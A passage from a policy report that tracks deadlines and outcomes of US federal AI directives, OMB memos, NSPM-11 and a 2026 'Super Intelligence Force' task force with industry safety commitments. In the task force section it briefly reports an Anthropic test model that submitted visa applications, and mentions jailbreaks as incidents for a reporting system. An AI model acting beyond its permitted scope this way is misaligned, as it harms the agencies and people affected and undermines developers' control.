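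The three late tasks are legally riskier. Axios described them as tough assignments on a tight timeline for agencies whose novel policies must survive in court. A state that lost broadband money because of Commerce's list would have a strong reason to sue. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) has urged the FTC to withdraw its proposal, arguing that it violates the First Amendment and that the commission cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. Arnold & Porter expects states to contest the FTC's theory too.

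Ninety days was also too short for public comment. To take comments for a month and finish by 11 March, the FTC would have needed a complete draft by about 9 February, 60 days after the signing, and would have had no time to read the replies. The order could have allowed for public comment by setting deadlines of 90 days for a proposal and 180 days for a final statement. Commerce's delay is harder to explain this way, because the secretary could apparently have published a list without consulting anyone outside the government. The difficulty may have been naming particular states, some of them run by the president's allies, but Commerce has not given a reason.

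When Axios asked about the missed deadlines, a White House spokesperson said the administration had carried out "many bold and successful policy initiatives". Another official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. Meanwhile, the law firm Proskauer advised employers to keep complying with state AI laws. The policy director of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

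### The national security memorandum

Sources disagree by a day on when Trump signed NSPM-11. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, dates it to 6 June 2026. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says he signed it "today", and the administration's website lists the fact sheet under 5 June. The due dates below are counted from 5 June because the official date is the better one to use.

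The memorandum sets 11 tasks with deadlines counted from its signing. The last column of the table is a judgment based on each task's wording.

| Due in 2026 | Task | What outsiders might see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 September | Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | A new version of the directive |
| 3 September | Issue a policy on AI in national security systems | The policy, if it is unclassified |
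| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | At most, an official's confirmation |
| 3 September | Write a roadmap for access to advanced computing | Perhaps a budget request |
| 3 October | Change buying procedures so that new AI models arrive faster | Revised rules or new contracts |
| 3 October | Form partnerships with companies to protect their AI technology | Announcements by the companies |
| 3 October | Start sharing data and AI models between agencies | Very little |
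| 3 October | Begin efforts to set up a reserve of outside AI experts | A call for applicants |
| 3 October | Develop and implement a training curriculum | Course materials |
| 3 October | Write a strategy for managing AI risks | The strategy, after White House review |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI systems | The methods, after review and "where appropriate" |

The weapons directive is the easiest of these to check and one of the most contentious. According to Klare, Anthropic insisted in contract talks in February 2026 that the Pentagon not use its Claude model to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. The Secretary of Defense responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court. An updated directive would show what limits the Pentagon sets itself on such weapons. Three searches found no update, but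 this is only weak evidence that the department missed its deadline, because it could have issued the update without much publicity.

Officials had a head start on at least one task. The memorandum gave the department 120 days to speed up buying models from multiple vendors. In May 2026, a month before Trump signed it, the department had announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. The agreements suggest that the department had already dealt with some of the obstacles, though they don't amount to new buying procedures.

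Some provisions have deadlines that depend on later events, or no deadline at all. Agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant waivers of up to a year, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. These deadlines can't be counted in advance, because each one starts only when an agency grants a waiver. National security agencies must also update their own policies after the new guidance comes out, but the memorandum sets no date for the first update. If the guidance is late, the updates can be late too without missing a deadline.

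### What GAO and the Wilson Center counted

GAO's September 2025 review contains the broadest official list of AI duties from this period, with 94 requirements from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. GAO included only requirements with something still to be delivered. It also described ten oversight and advisory groups with a role in federal AI, including OSTP and the National AI Advisory Committee.

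The list is unsuitable for measuring success because a one-time task drops off once an agency finishes it, so counting what remains would overstate failure. The education order is not among the six that GAO reviewed, and the Genesis Mission, the order on state laws and NSPM-11 all came later. The list is more useful for finding deadlines to check, such as those for OMB's guidance on unbiased AI and for agencies' AI strategies, which were due by 30 September 2025.

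The Wilson Center's audit of the action plan is the closest equivalent to Stanford's tracker. The center, a research institute in Washington, looked for public evidence available as of 27 August 2026 on each of the plan's 103 recommendations.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete, in the sense that agencies produced a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
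| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The audit's success rate is 68% if everything under way counts as a success, as in Stanford's 90% figure for the first tasks of Biden's order, and 7% if only finished outputs count. The audit measures progress on recommendations, not whether officials met deadlines, so neither of its rates is an on-time rate. Many of the recommendations also depend on construction, companies or money from Congress, while most tasks in executive orders call for a document or a decision.

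The Wilson Center found the best results where a department could carry out a recommendation by issuing a document. The order on state laws is an exception. Commerce owed two documents that needed no construction or foreign partners, and it published neither on time. A document's consequences can evidently delay officials as much as the work of producing it.

The center suggests that Congress require a regular public report on the 103 recommendations. The report would be more useful for checking whether deadlines were met if it gave the day officials finished each task, since even GAO's timeline gives only the month for the action plan and OMB's memoranda.

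### On-time and completion rates

Both rates below cover the six tasks whose outcomes are clear enough to judge: OMB's memoranda, the action plan, the litigation task force, Commerce's two documents and the FTC's statement. Commerce's documents count as incomplete because there is no sign that the department has published them since April.

| How the scorer treats the doubtful cases | On time | Completed |
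| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts the action plan as late and the FTC's proposal as incomplete | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Counts the action plan as on time and the FTC's proposal as complete | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Uses the first rule and also counts the FCC as due on 11 March | 1 of 7 (14%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

These rates are far below the 82% on-time rate calculated from GAO's dates for Biden's order. But the comparison is unfair to Trump's officials because GAO picked requirements with clear deliverables, while most of the evidence here concerns an order whose missed deadlines made the news. In the two cases outside that order, officials finished the work within about five weeks of the due date.

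The directives in the first table contain 27 tasks that have clearly come due, leaving out the FCC's proceeding and the education task force's teaching materials. The on-time rate for these tasks is 4% if officials missed every deadline whose outcome is unknown, and 85% if they met them all. The quickest way to narrow that range would be to look up the issue date of OMB's guidance on unbiased AI and check the seven Genesis Mission tasks. The outcomes of much of NSPM-11 will probably stay unknown unless an auditor with a security clearance examines them.

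## How the reports become policy, or do not

Even a late document can shape policy for years, and meeting the deadline doesn't guarantee that a document will have any effect. Much depends on who receives it and what powers they have. Agency heads have to follow an OMB memorandum, but Congress can ignore a White House recommendation. The table shows what happened to one document on each of five routes.

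| Route | Document | Who had to act on it | Result by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding guidance | OMB's memo on agencies' use of AI, March 2024 | Heads of federal agencies | OMB replaced it in April 2025 but kept most of its safeguards |
| Technical standards | NIST's generative AI profile, July 2024 | Anyone who chose to use it | Texas made it part of a legal defense |
| Regulation | Commerce's proposed reporting rule, September 2024 | Commerce, after public comment | No final rule found |
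| Further directives | AI action plan, July 2025 | The president and federal agencies | Three orders on the same day; NIST is revising its guide to AI risk |
| Legislation | White House legislative framework, March 2026 | Congress | Competing bills and apparently no law |

### Telling influence from coincidence

A report may not have caused a later policy that resembles it. Officials may have made the decision before the report existed, or a statute may have required both. For example, OMB urged agencies in March 2024 to adopt AI, and federal agencies' use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). But commercial AI tools were also spreading quickly, so the timing alone doesn't show that OMB's advice had any effect.

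Shared wording is better evidence, especially if it is distinctive and no law dictated it. A citation shows that the later writers knew of the report, but officials also cite documents to justify what they already planned. Officials' accounts can help, though people who wrote or commissioned a report have a reason to overstate its importance. The order of events matters because a report can repeat the directive that called for it. Another consideration is what would probably have happened without the report.

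### Guidance that outlived its order

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by Biden's OMB director (Young, 2024), required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. For AI that affects people's rights or safety, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices or stop using the system, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. The practices included assessing the system's likely effects, testing it in realistic conditions and continuing to monitor it.

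OMB had started this work before Biden's 150-day deadline began to run. Young (2023) published a draft under the same title on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The public could comment until 5 December, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Two days is too short to write and clear such a draft, so the signing can't have prompted it, although the people drafting the order and the memo probably worked together.

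Congress had also required this guidance in the AI in Government Act, and GAO recommended that OMB issue it. Young's final memo applied even to independent regulatory agencies, which Biden's order had left out, because the statutes defined "agency" more broadly. The order probably had more influence on the requirement for chief AI officers, since Young cited it as the source.

The memo stayed in force after Trump revoked the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). Trump's OMB director, Vought (2025), then replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, dated 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. Vought noted that the AI in Government Act required such a memo, which suggests that OMB could not have withdrawn the old one without replacing it.

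The two memos share a lot of wording. In both, a chief AI officer may waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that has no access to a vendor's model may test it by "querying the AI service and observing the outputs". The memos even share a mistake. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, "as well its justification", with the same word missing in 2024 and 2025. Vought's staff evidently worked from Young's text. (Brookings describes the public disclosure of waivers as new, but Young had already required it.)

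Some of the overlap comes from Congress. Both memos require agencies to post compliance plans every two years until 2036, and both cite the act for that rule. But the act only calls for guidance and doesn't dictate how OMB words its waiver procedure, so the matching sentences there are good evidence that the 2024 memo influenced the later one.

Vought merged AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one "high-impact" category and exempted small pilot projects. According to Brookings, his list of high-impact uses omits some earlier entries on election infrastructure and on copying a person's likeness without consent. He also gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices, 16 months after Young's deadline. In an announcement by the White House (2025), a senior OSTP official said the new memos would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", but the memos changed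 less than that statement suggests.

The safeguards have affected some of the AI that agencies use. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the 2026 deadline for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply.

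Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some systems. The Energy Department did this for two uses at its Oak Ridge laboratory, including Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. Those decisions may be correct, but they exempt the systems from the minimum practices. Homeland Security, Justice and three other departments did not answer FedScoop or post updated inventories. Homeland Security's AI uses include an app that lets agents photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database.

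### A federal profile in Texas law

NIST's profile on the risks of generative AI is voluntary, so it has an effect only if someone chooses to use it. The clearest case of its use is in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott signed a broad AI law on 22 June 2025, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

A company accused of breaking the Texas law can cite the profile in its defense, but law firms differ in how they describe who is protected. DLA Piper (2025) reads the defense as covering any defendant that substantially complies with the profile's most recent version. In Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025), the defense is for companies that discover a violation themselves, for instance by following the profile. The difference could matter to a company that followed the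 profile but learned of the violation from the state's attorney general.

Texas legislators cited the profile by title in a law signed five months after Trump revoked the order that had commissioned it. They didn't have to mention it, so the citation is very direct evidence of influence. The effect on companies is less certain. A company can base its defense on another recognized risk framework instead, and few companies may ever need the defense, because the attorney general must give them 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

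Because the law refers to the most recent version of the profile, NIST can change what counts as compliance in Texas by revising it, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

### A proposed rule with no ending

Biden's order also led to a proposed regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls within the Commerce Department, published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* on 11 September 2024.

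Under the rule, companies would have reported every quarter on AI models that used more than 10^26 computing operations, including their plans for the next six months. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule would also have covered clusters of fast-networked computers able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the threshold for models in about 12 days, which may be why Commerce wanted reports on both.

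The order almost certainly caused the proposal. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* names the order and the Defense Production Act as the proposal's main legal bases. But Commerce had too little time to finish the rule. It published the proposal 317 days after Biden signed the order, and Trump revoked the order 131 days later. The order was in force for 448 days in total, which is less time than the average federal rule takes.

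The Defense Production Act outlasted the order, so Commerce could in principle still finish the rule. Searches found neither a final version nor a notice withdrawing the proposal. The proposal seems to have stalled without a presidential order behind it.

A rule can also fail without a change of president. In March 2026, Trump's Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world. OMB's website showed that its review had ended, without a reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security (Freifeld 2026). This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one person who may not have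 taken part in the decision.

### An action plan and three orders

NIST's web page for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) dates the AI action plan to 23 July 2025, one day after the plan's deadline. Trump signed three AI orders that same day. Two of them match two of the three pillars listed in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The order on data-center permits matches the pillar on AI infrastructure, and the order on AI exports matches the one on international diplomacy and security.

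The finished plan can't have led to the orders. Lawyers and agencies normally need time to review an order, so White House staff must have prepared both at the same time. Work on the plan may have shaped the orders, or Trump may have settled on the orders first and had his advisers write the plan around them. Dated drafts could show which happened.

The plan's effect on NIST is easier to trace. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, matches the institute's work to tasks in the plan. One task was to support the science of measuring AI models, which NIST would probably have done anyway, so citing the plan there is weak evidence of its influence. Another was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's general guide to AI risk. NIST is unlikely to have done that on its own initiative, and its web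 page cites the plan as the source of the instruction. The plan has therefore changed NIST's work, but the revision is still in progress and the published guide has not changed yet.

One directive can also lead to another that outlasts it. Section 4.8 of Biden's order called for a memorandum on AI in national security systems, which became National Security Memorandum 25. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the memorandum stayed in place until he replaced it with a new directive, NSPM-11, in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 says the older memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

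### Recommendations that Congress could ignore

Trump told two advisers, Michael Kratsios of OSTP and David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, to recommend a federal AI law. They produced a framework with 27 recommendations in seven policy areas. Sacks's 130-day term ended days after the framework's release on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), so he no longer had an official position from which to promote it.

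Trump had already decided in his order that the proposed federal law should override conflicting state AI laws. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports that the advisers' framework would leave states free to protect children and enforce zoning laws. Trump had already asked for similar exceptions in his order, which shows his influence on the framework. The advisers seem to have added the exceptions for state laws on fraud and consumer protection. *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen, says the framework in practice turns the administration's existing position into a request to Congress.

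The Trump administration's AI policy framework asked Congress to enact legislation but left most of the drafting to others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) notes that the framework does not explain how to translate its proposals into legislation.

Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill, the "Trump America AI Act", on 18 March, two days before the framework came out. The law firm Alston & Bird found that her draft broadly matched the framework's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. The overlap does not establish that the framework influenced the bill. Blackburn may have seen an early version, the advisers may have borrowed from her, or both may have followed positions that Trump had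 held for months.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed with a draft that would override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programs into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The time limit may have been needed to win support from both parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft shares the framework's central idea, but this is weak evidence that the framework influenced it, because Trump was already campaigning against state AI laws before the framework existed.

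Congress didn't move quickly on any of these proposals. By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that the process might not be quick. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Late that month, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

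Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). His plan is far from the "minimally burdensome national standard" that the White House requested. Some less divisive parts of the framework could still pass. EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) predicted that child safety and workforce training would move faster than overriding state laws. If they do, the framework may not be the main reason, since both parties already liked those ideas.

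### A memorandum with few takers

OMB's 2020 memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI led to little, since GAO found several of the required plans years overdue. But in April 2025, OMB Director Russell Vought still referred agencies to the memorandum for advice on AI outside the government.

Part of the reason was that OSTP did not tell agencies which of them had to respond. Agencies could also send their plans to OMB privately, so outsiders were unlikely to notice a missing one. By contrast, agencies had to post their plans for following the 2024 memo on their websites, where Stanford's researchers could count them.

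The Commerce Department's 2024 report on open-weight models is harder to judge by its results. Biden asked for advice, and a report can succeed without any visible change in policy if it leads a president to leave something alone. Showing that this report mattered would require an account from someone involved in the decision or a record of a restriction that officials considered and dropped.

### Do reports inform decisions or postpone them?

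Critics argue that commissions and studies let politicians look busy while putting off hard choices. In a letter of 19 November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and that each day of inaction brought the dangers of AI closer (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had organized private meetings on AI for senators. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls these meetings a "consequential mistake" and a missed opportunity to lay a sound foundation for AI policy. Three years later, Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set limits on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

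But Hickok and Rotenberg object mainly to the secrecy. They supported Schumer's aim of bipartisan legislation, and public hearings would also have taken time. Hickenlooper doesn't oppose further study either, and in the same letter he proposed a select committee on AI to help the Senate keep up with the technology.

Defenders of reports can point to OMB's memo on agencies' use of AI and to NIST's profile. OMB consulted the public before setting rules for the whole government, and a later administration with different politics kept much of the result. Texas legislators could refer to NIST's finished profile instead of writing their own technical standard. Without this preparatory work, officials in a hurry might have written worse rules or copied them from the companies they were meant to oversee.

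Whether the reports delay policy, as critics say, depends largely on whether anyone is waiting for them before acting. Trump did not wait for his advisers' legislative framework. The Justice Department set up its task force against state AI laws more than two months before the framework came out, so the report can hardly have delayed the administration's campaign. The reporting rule for large models fits the critics' view better. Commerce spent most of a year preparing a proposal, which left too little time for public comment and a final decision before the presidency changed hands. Companies never had to follow the rule, though the comments might have improved it.

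Van Hollen's plan calls for enforceable limits immediately, while a joint committee of both chambers helps oversee AI and Congress works on longer-term rules. A president can do something similar within the executive branch by ordering interim guidance along with a report and setting a date for officials to accept or reject the report's recommendations. The president can't impose such a date on Congress, so recommendations for legislation remain the easiest to leave unanswered.

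## The Super Intelligence Force and its 120-day report

The Super Intelligence Force most likely has until Friday 12 February 2027 to report on how the government should handle AI. Trump announced the task force in a social media post, and its members later adopted a charter. The charter's text does not appear to be public, so outsiders have to infer the deadline, the report's recipient and much of the assignment from news reports.

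### A post and a charter

Trump announced the formation of the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on Sunday 4 October 2026. The Wall Street Journal had reported the plan a day earlier, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The members adopted the charter at their first official meeting on Thursday 15 October.

The public record on the task force contains only Trump's post and journalists' accounts of the charter, though he may have signed a directive privately. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log of official documents and statements, records that the White House had posted no order or memorandum on the task force by the evening of 5 October. Later searches did not find the charter's text.

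A president doesn't need a numbered order to ask his own officials for advice. But without a public text, people outside the government can't compare what the Super Intelligence Force does with the members and function it was given. They could do this for the White House AI Council because Biden's executive order creating it listed its members and described its function.

The task force also has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its members can use the powers of their regular jobs, but the task force probably can't order an AI company to do anything. Trump could dissolve it with another post.

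### The order on the name

On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). In it, he told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications and gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. The order did not create the task force, although both have "super intelligence" in their names.

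Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Until Congress acts, "super intelligence" in the order means whatever "artificial intelligence" already meant in law. But AI developers typically use the term for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A report on the risks of super intelligence could therefore cover every AI system in use or only machines that don't exist yet, and the task force will have to make clear which it means.

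Kratsios's 60 days ended on Saturday 28 November, or Monday 30 November under the weekend rule that courts use. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. The proposal goes to the president, so Kratsios could have delivered it without a public announcement.

The instruction to change the wording has no deadline, and agencies have followed it unevenly. On 2 October the administration's AI website used "AI" 45 times and never used "super intelligence". By 29 October the site's name was SI.gov and it no longer used "AI", according to Inside the Suits. Giella reported that some agencies were still using the old term on 6 December.

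### Four leaders and two regular participants

The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Trump named four leaders. Two other officials have taken part in the work, but it is unclear whether they are members.

| Official | Regular job | Part in the task force |
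| --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; helps run the working group on the companies' accord |
| Emil Michael | Undersecretary at the Pentagon and its chief technology officer | Vice chair; builds the incident-reporting system |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Vice chair |
| Scott Kupor | Director of OPM | Vice chair |
| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Helps run the working group on the accord |
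| Michael Kratsios | Director of OSTP | Attended the task force's meeting with AI companies in December |

Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so he can draw on what they know about foreign AI programs and cyberattacks. Ferguson can act against companies that deceive consumers. None of the four leaders runs the Commerce Department, Treasury or Homeland Security, which do most of the government's existing civilian work on AI standards, the cybersecurity clearinghouse and protecting civilian networks. If the report gives those departments new responsibilities, the task force will need their cooperation.

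The vice chairs' agencies already had AI tasks from earlier directives, such as the FTC's policy statement and the Pentagon's update of its weapons directive. The task force adds a report covering the whole government.

### Aims that pull against each other

Officials have described the assignment in different ways. According to Deccan Chronicle, Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would assess the technology's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation. In his post, Trump assigned it to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He also wanted it to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives.

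Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave more weight to safeguards. When asked at a press conference in Athens what the government should do to stop AI companies from building systems that could threaten humanity, he said the task force would examine possible regulatory measures, safeguards and ways to get the most economic and strategic benefit from the technology, according to Prokerala's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026).

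These aims can coexist only if the task force decides what counts as too much regulation. Suppose it concludes that dangerous biological capabilities call for mandatory testing before a model's release. Clayton could say that such a rule is justified and so isn't overregulation, but a critic in the administration could reply that he had been told to prevent such rules. A risk assessment is also less credible if its authors have promised in advance to avoid one kind of answer.

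On 29 September, before the task force existed, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, which fits that preference better than Rubio's description. It may still recommend some in February, since a task force would not usually start drafting rules at its first meeting.

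A second conflict is that the task force needs companies to share information about failures they could otherwise keep quiet, but it has also threatened those companies. A company that expects punishment has a reason to report less, especially while reporting is voluntary.

It isn't clear from public accounts of the charter whether the task force has a budget or an end date, or who decides when its members disagree. It's also unclear whether the task force's report will adopt, revise or ignore the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which already answered part of the question about the federal role.

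### Counting the 120 days

| Clock starts | Day 120 | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 October 2026, when Trump announced the task force | Monday 1 February 2027 | No report states that the clock started then |
| 15 October 2026, when the members adopted the charter | Friday 12 February 2027 | Semafor states it, and The Next Web repeats it |

The later date has better support. Gold wrote in Semafor that adopting the charter was "kicking off" the 120-day window. Stan gave the same starting point in The Next Web but cited Semafor, so the two articles count as one source. The Wall Street Journal's report, as Deccan Chronicle relays it, gives the window's length but not its starting date.

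The charter could still contradict Semafor and start the 120 days at the announcement, though this is less likely. In that case, the task force had used 11 days by its first official meeting, and a report delivered between 2 and 12 February would be late. It is sensible to treat 12 February as the deadline and note this possibility.

Counting the 120 days from the charter's adoption also gave the members some control over their deadline. If they had waited another month to adopt it, the report would have been due in March. They took only 11 days, so they don't seem to have used this to delay the report. But since they adopted the charter, they may also be able to amend it, which could move the date.

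Neither date falls on a weekend or federal holiday, so the task force can't claim extra days on that ground. The Monday after 12 February is Washington's Birthday, a federal holiday, but a report that appeared on Tuesday 16 February would still be four days late.

No public document requires the task force to publish its report. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, so it will probably deliver the report to them, and they could keep it private, as the White House has done with the testing framework for AI models. Some of the evidence will probably be classified because the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force. The task force could issue a public report with a classified annex, the arrangement Congress required for the Pentagon's AI steering committee.

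### The science advisers' report

The main known input is the risk report that the task force commissioned from PCAST, the president's council of science advisers. It covers three subjects.

The government has already done the most work on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The task force can draw on the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws and, if it exists, the classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Biosecurity and dual-use applications cover research that could help people cure or cause diseases, and the advisers will have to judge how much an AI model adds to what a trained biologist could do without it.

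"Model control and accountability" is the vaguest of the three. It presumably covers whether developers can keep an AI system within the limits they set and who is responsible when it exceeds them. In October the task force had an example in its first case, which involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Stan. In such a case, Anthropic would need to explain how the model could do this, and the government would need to decide what the company owed the agency that received the applications.

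All three subjects are about risk. Clayton's description of the task force also includes opportunities, so the members need another source for those. Jobs, schools and the division of power between Washington and the states also have no headings of their own.

PCAST's deadline is unclear. Biden gave the council 180 days for a report on AI in scientific research. If the current council also took 180 days from 15 October, it would finish on 13 April 2027, two months after the task force's deadline. To be useful in February, PCAST would have to cover three difficult subjects in well under 120 days, with Thanksgiving and Christmas in between. The advisers might instead send the task force a draft or a short summary.

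PCAST's report may be easier for outsiders to obtain than the task force's, because PCAST has members from outside the government and so should normally be subject to the open-meeting rules for advisory committees.

Trump also said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune. This is a much broader group than the guests at the September meeting, who were mainly company executives and officials. The other groups' influence will depend on when the task force consults them. A church group or consumer organization consulted in late January can comment on a nearly finished report but is unlikely to change its recommendations.

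### Reporting incidents to the government

Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord that AI chief executives signed in September. Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems.

When the four leaders announced the plan, they warned the industry that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and that the same went for late notification and inadequate corrections. As Stan quotes it, the warning gives no time limit, so a company can't tell from it when a notification becomes late. The system would also need a definition of an incident. Counting every jailbreak could lead companies to send thousands of reports that nobody has time to read, but if only serious harm counts, the warnings may come too late to help.

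The task force gives its leaders no obvious way to penalize a company, but their agencies have other powers. In 2026, the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute, and the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict two of its models. Companies may therefore take the warning seriously even though the reporting system is voluntary. But Anthropic, for one, would be reporting its failures to a system that a senior Pentagon official built. It may reasonably want to know who else can see the reports and whether the Pentagon could use them in a contract dispute.

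An incident reporting system would be valuable for the February report because it would replace some guesses about risk with a record of what has gone wrong. But it would have to start soon, because even if companies had begun reporting on 1 December, the task force would have had only about ten weeks of incidents to study.

### Dates for the companies

The companies' deadlines come from the accord and are separate from the task force's 120-day deadline. They are promises by private companies, not instructions from the president to officials.

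Executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the same day Trump signed the order on terminology. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the two as separate documents. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Trump has called it "morally binding". The Associated Press wrote that it would effectively let the companies police themselves.

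The dates followed on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Semafor's Ashley Gold first reported the story, citing a Trump administration official, and the White House published the commitments on X that evening. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to them.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What an outsider could check |
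| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | An announcement, though some companies may only rename an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| Sunday 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
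| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | Little; a company that tried and failed has kept its word |

Only the roadmap has to be public. The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December, announce that it had met its commitment, and receive the first audit a year later. The promise about the board committee is even weaker because the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting.

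Six companies have five commitments each, 30 in total, with 18 due in December and 12 in January. These are best counted company by company, because a White House statement that "the companies" had met their deadlines could obscure that one of them had not.

Both company dates come before the task force's report is due on 12 February, so its members will be able to see whether the first round of self-regulation worked before they recommend what the government should do. They will have only 12 days after the January deadline to take the results into account.

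### Self-regulation, for and against

Most published assessments of the task force are conditional. Commentators tend to accept that the government should do something like this but disagree about whether voluntary commitments are enough.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, takes one of the more favorable views of the task force. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the justification for it is clear, because the United States should lead in identifying new security threats and safety risks. He thinks self-regulation by the AI industry can be effective, but argues that safety, security and public trust also require work with other interested groups, including the government.

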